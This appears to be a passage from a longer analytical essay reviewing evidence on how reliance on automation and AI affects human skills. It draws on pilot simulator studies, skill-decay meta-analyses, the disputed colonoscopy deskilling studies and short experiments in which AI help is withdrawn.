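Forecasters with access to several good models predicted storm paths less accurately than the best of those models did. They may have given that model too little weight, much as the western offices once did with MOS, although the best model is easier to identify after the season than during it. Forecasters still decide what to tell the public. Writing for Britain's Met Office, Ramsdale argues in *Beyond the forecast* (2026) that human expertise still matters beside AI. That may well be true, but forecasters are now less likely to show it by outperforming the computer on an average day.

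### Which practice delegation takes away

US rain forecasters in the 1970s got a lot of practice at estimating the chance of rain. If a machine had taken over the forecast and the office had stopped asking forecasters for probabilities, they would still have seen whether it rained, but they would have had no estimates of their own to compare with the outcome. The laboratory studies suggest that seeing outcomes without such estimates does little for calibration.

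Most people whose decisions are now passing to machines never had a record of how confident they were in each judgement and how it turned out. A hiring manager may say that a candidate "looks promising", or a loan officer that an applicant "seems risky", but they rarely write down a probability such as 70%, and nobody sorts last year's judgements by confidence to check them against outcomes. Delegation can't take away calibration training that these people never received, but it could still leave them worse calibrated if their accuracy declines and their confidence does not.

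They may have had a different kind of practice, handling many cases and learning how some of them ended. This can teach people to tell cases apart even if it leaves them overconfident, and they lose it when the cases are delegated. How much they lose depends on which outcomes they used to see. A loan officer saw which of her borrowers defaulted and could learn from that. She didn't see whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so she loses no feedback when those decisions are delegated.

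In the western forecast offices, automation also gave forecasters a kind of practice they had lacked. MOS provided a standard to beat, and headquarters used it to show them each week how much their own judgement had helped. This worked only because they were still making their own forecasts.

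## How quickly unused skills fade, and whether people notice

The western forecasters kept making forecasts every day, so their records can't show how quickly an unused skill fades. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s, mostly by teaching people a task and retesting them after a period without practice. On average, people lose a good deal within a year, but the loss varies so much between tasks that the average is a poor predictor of the loss in any particular job.

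### Losses after training

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies of adults who had learned a complex or work-related skill. It measured each loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A loss of one standard deviation would move someone from the middle of a newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

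The article's summary gives an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, but its table gives about 1.3, based on only three results. A loss of 1.3 puts the average person at about the 10th percentile of the newly trained group. The article mistakenly describes this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. The figure is a person's rank in the group and doesn't measure how much of the skill remains.

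The average loss was 1.0 standard deviation after gaps of one to seven days, 1.5 in the second week, and less than 0.7 after one to three months. People don't regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the studies with short gaps must have used different tasks from those with long gaps. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less.

The type of task and the way researchers tested it made a large difference:

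| Comparison | Smaller average loss | Larger average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental task | Physical, 0.75 | Mental, 1.15 |
| How researchers scored the task | Speed, 0.32 | Accuracy, 1.00 |
| Conditions at the later test | Same as in training, 0.94 | Different, 2.07 |
| Real-world or artificial task | Real-world, 0.93 | Artificial, 0.98 |

The mental tasks included solving problems and making decisions, so they are closer to professional judgement than the physical tasks are. The figure for different conditions is based on only four results, but it is a reason for concern about emergencies, which rarely resemble training.

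A much larger review by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills with a physical component, from sports to medical procedures. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by about 0.06. It took roughly six and a half months for people to lose half of the accuracy they had gained in training, and 13 months to lose half of the speed.

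Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind that review, shows how much of the original gain would remain at other times:

| Months without regular use | Gain left in accuracy | Gain left in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% |

These percentages come from straight lines fitted to widely scattered results. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between studies, and 5% of the variation in speed. Only 29 of the 493 gaps were longer than six months.

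Accuracy also faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, by about 0.11 standard deviations a month. Even occasional chances to perform the task slowed the loss by about 0.06 a month, a large effect compared with the overall average loss of 0.08. An employee who still does an automated task a few times a year may therefore keep much more of the skill than one who never does it.

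Tatel found that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. This need not contradict the large losses on mental tasks in the 1998 review, because a complex task here means one with many steps, or with steps that depend on one another or keep changing, and it can still be mostly physical. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 dissertation by Wang, treats complexity and mental demand separately. It found only modest losses on complex tasks but greater losses where the mental demands were higher. Tatel reports that Wang's average loss reached about 0.7 standard deviations after three to six months, and that there were no data on longer gaps.

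The largest review is the least informative about judgement because it left out skills with no physical component. It would not have included a loan officer's assessment of a borrower, for example.

### Overlearning and relearning

Nearly all of these studies trained people for hours or weeks, whereas a professional may have done the job for 20 years. "Overlearning" is psychologists' term for continuing to practise a task after first getting it right, and earlier reviewers thought it was the best protection against losing a skill. Arthur and colleagues could barely test this, because only 30 of their 178 results included information about overlearning, and the amounts of overlearning in those were similar. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper that found a moderate benefit.

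Researchers don't agree on when learning ends and overlearning begins. Some count a task as mastered after one attempt without errors, others after three, and people often keep getting faster long after that. In a study by Bahrick, cited by Arthur and colleagues, people with earlier training remembered more than others who had scored just as well at the end of the course. A veteran and a recent trainee with the same test score may therefore forget at different rates.

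Experienced people may also recover a lost skill quickly. Tatel describes how the psychologist Edgar Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then practised again for 11 days. Another early researcher, Hill, tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these studies, people performed worse at first but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

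Tatel suggests that the saying about never forgetting how to ride a bicycle is really about relearning. A few wobbles while relearning do no harm on a quiet road, but in resuscitation the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. In one study he cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

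Many studies also overstate how well skills last, because they average a person's score over several attempts at the later test, and people relearn some of the skill during those attempts. In more than a quarter of the results that Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer.

### Pilots who could still fly by hand

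Airline pilots are a better test of automation's effects, because they keep working while it does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly by hand, but only two still practised even occasionally with all the automatic guidance off.

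The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. A copilot working with the researchers did tasks on request but didn't point out mistakes.

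Most of the hand-flying was good. During arrivals without the autopilot or its guidance display, pilots left their course on one of 48 occasions. They missed the assigned speed on seven of 48, compared with four when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could be due to chance. The missed approach was harder, and pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown versions.

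The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what to do next. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers were counting.

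The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, as happened at the start of the Air France 447 accident in 2009, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off four or more times.

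About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. While the flight computer was navigating, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills may depend on whether they follow what the automation is doing.

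That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand. Some of the failures might have confused pilots in any era. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with strange instrument readings coped no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

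### Recent practice and steady hands

Other studies found that hand-flying skills decline too. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline who had just passed their annual licence check. They flew an approach and a missed approach by hand in a simulator, with one engine shut down and a crosswind. Ebbatson and colleagues published the main results in 2010.

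The pilots' performance was significantly related to their recent practice but not to their total flying hours. In the previous month they had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand, three on average. Those who had flown fewer tended to hold their speed less steadily during the approach, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. Hours spent in older, less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls but not to how accurately the aircraft followed its path.

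Of the more than 70 measures of performance Ebbatson examined, twelve appeared to be related to pilots' recent practice at flying by hand, compared with about four expected by chance. However, pilots could choose to fly by hand, and those who were good at it may have done so more often.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less open to that objection, because it compares pilots by the routes they flew. The 126 randomly selected pilots flew an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. But long-haul pilots get less practice partly because they make fewer landings, which would be true even without an autopilot, so automation can't explain the whole difference.

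### Why the pilot studies differ

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, while Ebbatson measured small variations in speed and in how pilots moved the controls. If a pilot's speed typically varies by 2 knots when she is in practice and 3 knots when she is not, the variation has grown by half, but she will still rarely be 10 knots off. Casner and colleagues did see some weaknesses in hand-flying, which they described as "rustiness".

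Their study was also too small to detect the effect of recent practice reliably. With 16 pilots, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so an effect as strong as the 0.44 correlation in the British study would usually have been missed. The pilots also had about three times as many flying hours as the British ones, and most of the tasks they flew were easier than an approach on one engine.

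Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but usually stay within safe limits, and that planning and diagnosis suffer more. The 1998 review found the same contrast between physical and mental tasks, as did a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their physical control of the aircraft but forgotten many of the procedures. The navigation and failure tests are probably the better guide to how skills fade in people whose work consists mainly of judgement.

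### Accountants who lost their software

In 2023 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a case study of an accounting firm that had used software for more than a decade to automate its fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how much value buildings and equipment lose each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do routine tasks for which they were still responsible.

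Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. The more the accountants relied on the software, the more complacent they and their managers became. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. As their understanding weakened, they had to rely on the software even more.

Each loss of skill makes the next one harder to notice. An accountant who understands the calculation can spot a strange figure, and finding out why it is strange refreshes her understanding. Once she no longer knows what the figure should look like, she has less reason to investigate. The accounts keep coming out right, so neither she nor her manager sees any sign of a problem.

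The study is a detailed account of one firm, with no measurements of what the accountants could do before the software arrived. It doesn't show how common such losses are or how long this one took. It does show that the loss can affect everyday work, whereas the pilots had most trouble with situations they rarely met. Pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks, and the accountants had no equivalent.

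### Whether people notice their own decline

The accountants and their managers seem to have been largely unaware of the loss of skill until the software was gone. Pilots are more likely to suspect that their skills have faded. In the British study, 77% said that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse, 16% saw no change and 7% thought their skills had improved.

That doesn't tell us whether the pilots were right, because Ebbatson had no earlier scores to compare with theirs. Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted, and the rest as tolerable but weaker. At least about half of the pilots must therefore have reported a decline and still flown well. They may have been comparing themselves with a higher standard they used to reach, or repeating a worry common in their profession.

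Doctors also seem to have some sense of when they are out of practice. Tatel cites a study in which military physicians returning from deployment were less confident about procedures they had rarely done while away (exposure and confidence had a correlation of 0.64). Trainee doctors who had spent time away doing research felt less proficient at complex technical skills when they came back, and their supervisors agreed.

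People can misjudge how much of a skill they still have. In 2008 Gillen compared pilots' ratings of their own manual flying with their performance in a simulator. The pilots overrated themselves, and on average they flew below the standard required for certification. They may have overrated themselves just as much before they used automation, so the result is better evidence of overconfidence than of an unnoticed decline.

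People can notice that a skill has declined and still underestimate by how much. Suppose an auditor used to judge 95% of files correctly and knew it. After some years of relying on a program, she would get 80% right without it but thinks she would get 90%. If a survey asked whether her skill had declined, she would truthfully say yes, yet she now overestimates her accuracy by 10 points. Because her answer wouldn't reveal this overconfidence, researchers would have to ask people to predict their score on a test and then have them take it without the program.

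Occasional practice probably helps people keep a skill and notice when it is fading. A pilot who flies an approach by hand can feel that it is harder than it used to be, while an accountant whose software prepares every entry has no similar chance to notice a decline.

### Veterans and newcomers

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and newcomers learn only to use the software, about 35% of the people who did the work by hand will still be there after ten years. When the software fails, the firm will perform poorly both because the veterans have forgotten some of the skill and because the newcomers never learned it. A case study that begins after the failure can't easily separate these two causes.

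If the early typing studies are a fair guide, veterans should need only a short refresher to recover their skills, although their first few attempts may be poor. Newcomers would need the full training, and the firm may no longer have anyone to give it.

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from veterans. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying may not hold if airlines reduce initial hand-flying training, because all of their pilots had mastered the skill before automation took over. Bainbridge's first generation of plant operators had likewise learned manual control before their plants were automated.

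Newcomers can still learn something in an automated workplace. Many of the British pilots who thought their manual flying had improved were young, and they credited their growing experience of large jets. But they had already learned to fly smaller aircraft by hand, and the airline still let them fly some approaches manually. A trainee accountant whose software prepares every entry from the first day has neither advantage.

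## The dispute over endoscopists who worked with AI

Unlike the accountants and Casner's pilots, endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, have records of how well they worked before automation arrived. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that once experienced endoscopists had begun using AI on some days, they found fewer growths on days without it than they had before. Doctors and researchers still disagree about the reason.

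### Finding growths and missing them

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly drawing the tube back. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can often remove them on the spot. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

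The AI analyses the camera's picture and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. The system described in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) draws a green box around it. The AI can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold, so the doctor still has to bring the whole lining into view. The AI also raises many false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 per examination, most of them brief.

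Doctors soon learn whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, because a laboratory examines the tissue, but they learn very little about the growths they miss. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Researchers can measure this by examining the same patients twice, but in ordinary practice doctors discover a miss only if a later examination finds the growth or the patient develops cancer. That can take years, and the doctor who missed the growth may never find out.

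AI may improve this selective feedback a little. In trials summarised in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI reduced the share of adenomas missed from 35.3% to 16.1%, so some of its boxes must mark growths the doctor would have overlooked. A doctor who notices this learns of the mistake at once.

### The fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) studied four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors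 time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a starting rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

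On days when they used the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. This rate was higher than on AI-free days but lower than before the AI was introduced, though either difference could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI. Those trials compared examinations with and without it. If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, this comparison makes AI look more helpful than it is. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked unaided in each trial had also been using AI.

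The Polish doctors could hardly have noticed the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% themselves. One doctor would need about 420 examinations before the change and 420 after it for a fall of that size to amount to two standard errors, and these doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients seen after the change differed from those seen before it in ways that affect the detection rate. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone can't explain the result, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, and the median age fell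 only from 62 to 59.

Unrecorded differences between patients are a more serious problem. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients in their main comparison had come for an examination. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons not reflected in their age, sex or recorded symptoms.

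The doctors may also have been busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and screening examinations had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but as Zhou points out, the study had none.

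The result also depends heavily on the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

Rates also fell more at centres where they had started higher. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers took this as a sign that "even highly skilled practitioners can be influenced". In their paper, they also acknowledge that regression to the mean may have played a part. A group that does unusually well for three months, partly by luck, will probably do less well in the next three. This could explain why some groups' rates fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers didn't select these doctors for their high rates.

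Margondai and colleagues also object that other measures of performance did not clearly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for one of those measures, the average number of adenomas found per examination. It fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the detection rate fell by almost the same proportion. The fall in the average just missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

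The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, which doctors found at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But they found only about 90 of these, and the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of nearly half. The doctors may have missed mainly small growths, or the study may have been too small to show that they also missed dangerous ones.

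The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Two Israeli doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, were concerned about serrated polyps, which are hard to see and which the study had not counted. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss might be greater for these polyps. They described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test both this possibility and whether the effect was genuine.

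### Lost skill or lower effort

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill and used it less. After the AI arrived, they still did 648 of the study's 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. In Tatel's review of skill decay, even occasional practice slowed the loss considerably, so it would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience forgot how to spot an adenoma in three months while practising this often. Osmani also doubted that a true loss of skill could happen so quickly, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits.

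Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that make a change of habits plausible. In one, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less over the picture when AI was marking polyps. In the other, people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark polyps may search less widely when working without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the longer-term change "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, for example through regular AI-free sessions. The reason a doctor misses an adenoma on an AI-free day makes no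 difference to the patient, but it matters to the hospital, because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

The results on AI days don't fit the simplest version of this explanation. If doctors had searched less carefully only when the AI was off, their detection rate with it on should have been at least as high as the earlier 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. They may have searched less carefully on AI days too, with the AI making up only part of the difference. The rate would also have fallen on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

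Better data could separate these possibilities:

- Centres without AI, observed over the same months, would show whether detection rates were falling anyway.
- Inspection times and eye tracking on AI-free days would show whether doctors were searching less.
- A test on recorded examinations with known adenomas, before and after the AI arrived, would measure skill more directly, especially if doctors had a strong reason to do their best. If they still found as many adenomas in the recordings but fewer in the clinic, lower effort would be the likely cause.
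- The timing of the change would also help. Effort can drop within days and recover as soon as doctors know that the AI has gone for good. A loss of skill should grow with the amount of AI use and take some practice to reverse.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on recovery. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that didn't require waiting for laboratory results.

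| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They seem to have kept some of this gain afterwards, but most of the apparent improvement comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and two of them had low detection rates from the start. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times what they had been before the AI (0.79 to 1.34). The doctors also gained experience between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

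For the experienced doctors, who are more like the Polish ones, the odds of detection after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). That range rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it doesn't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest adenomas.

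Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the experienced Norwegians got worse while using AI, they had largely recovered by the time they had done 100 or more examinations without it. An average over the whole phase can't show whether they did badly in the first week.

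Another possibility is that these doctors never relied on the AI, which didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. A doctor who ignores the alerts delegates very little to the AI and so is unlikely to lose much skill. The interviews also make the Polish result more puzzling, because the Polish doctors were highly experienced too, though they couldn't choose which days the AI was on.

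### A Japanese hospital over three years

The study most often contrasted with the Polish one comes from a hospital in Yokohama. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors there from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, so doctors worked under both conditions. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, from a pool of 5,717 eligible patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these examinations.

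Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference summary of the study, that doctors detected adenomas in 40.5% of examinations with AI and 32.4% without it. To see whether the doctors' unaided skill improved or declined, the researchers kept a running tally of results from the examinations without AI, in blocks of 50, and compared it with set limits for acceptable performance. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived did better than the acceptable level and seemed to keep improving. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

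This is good evidence against a steady decline over three years of mixed practice, but weaker evidence that doctors learned from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used AI. Counting how many doctors meet a fixed standard can also miss a modest loss of skill, because a doctor who starts well above the standard can get somewhat worse and still meet it.

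Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, 31 compared with 16. They suggest that the AI's boxes may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed. If the groups did differ, the same weakness could affect the researchers' other comparisons. It would affect the tally less, because the tally follows unaided examinations over time, unless the patients in the AI-free rooms also changed over the three years.

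The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese study's results reassuring but notes that some of the researchers developed the AI system. It wrongly attributes the fall in the Polish study mainly to less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were veterans. The two studies conflict less than the editorial implies, because the Polish researchers looked for a drop in the first few months and the Japanese researchers looked for a trend over three years. A brief drop followed by recovery would fit both. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies and on the Norwegian trial.

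### Doctors who trained with AI

All of these doctors had learned to find polyps before they used AI. Orzeszko and colleagues studied newcomers, for whom Bainbridge's argument is more worrying. They compared three Polish doctors trained with AI to three trained conventionally. Each had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training, and the researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI.

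The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more serrated and other flat polyps (12.5% compared with 7.1%) and seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although 38% of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training may have taught the doctors to look more carefully. The opposite habit may have hurt the experienced Polish doctors' performance.

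Chance differences between the 6,000 patients are unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the doctors could, because there were only six of them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates ranging from 14% to 36% among trainees. If trainees' true rates typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least 5 points about one time in five, even if their training had no effect. The researchers also did not randomly assign the trainees to the two kinds of training.

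The result is still hard to reconcile with a large loss from training with AI. But the trainees had supervisors as well as green boxes, much as the students in the calculator studies still had teachers who taught them arithmetic. A trainee who learned mainly by responding to the boxes might do much worse without them.

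## Experiments in which AI help is given and then withdrawn

An experiment can avoid most of the problems that make the colonoscopy studies hard to interpret. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI assistant, then test everyone without it. The groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so if their test scores differ, the AI is probably the cause.

The sessions usually last between 15 minutes and two hours, so they can't show what years of use would do. Most participants are students or people learning something new, not experienced professionals. The control group also practises during the experiment, so people who had AI may score lower because they learned less, even if they lost nothing they knew before.

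Most of these experiments also control only whether people have AI, not how they use it. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts them in a separate tier for this reason. People decide whether to ask for an explanation or an answer, and those who ask for answers may have been less skilled or less motivated to begin with.

### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, run online with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given the solutions in advance, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip a problem without penalty,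 and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention test removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed would have failed all three test problems, both groups would score about 55% with them included. That assumption is extreme,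 but a milder one could still explain much of the difference between the groups.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had AI. The researchers dropped people who solved none of them or failed the attention test, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a panel showing solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the test, so both groups had to get used to a changed screen. The gap shrank to six percentage points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The small rise in skipping could easily be due to chance.

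The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. Their session had been much like the control group's, yet they did 12 points better, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, though the three easy problems hadn't shown this. Lower ability or motivation may also explain some of the low scores among people who asked for answers, but it can't explain the six-point gap between the full groups.

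Lower effort is a plausible explanation for the difference, as it was with the Polish endoscopists, especially since participants earned the same however many problems they solved. Ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly have made adults forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting instant answers, people find working alone slower and more tiring. The control group had also just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had only copied solutions. The test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

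### Engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of software engineers learning something new. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. All 52 participants already programmed in Python, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

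The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

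The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. PPC Land reported that the control group, who worked without AI, ran into three times as many errors during the tasks. They had to fix these errors alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of what they learned.

They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
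|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
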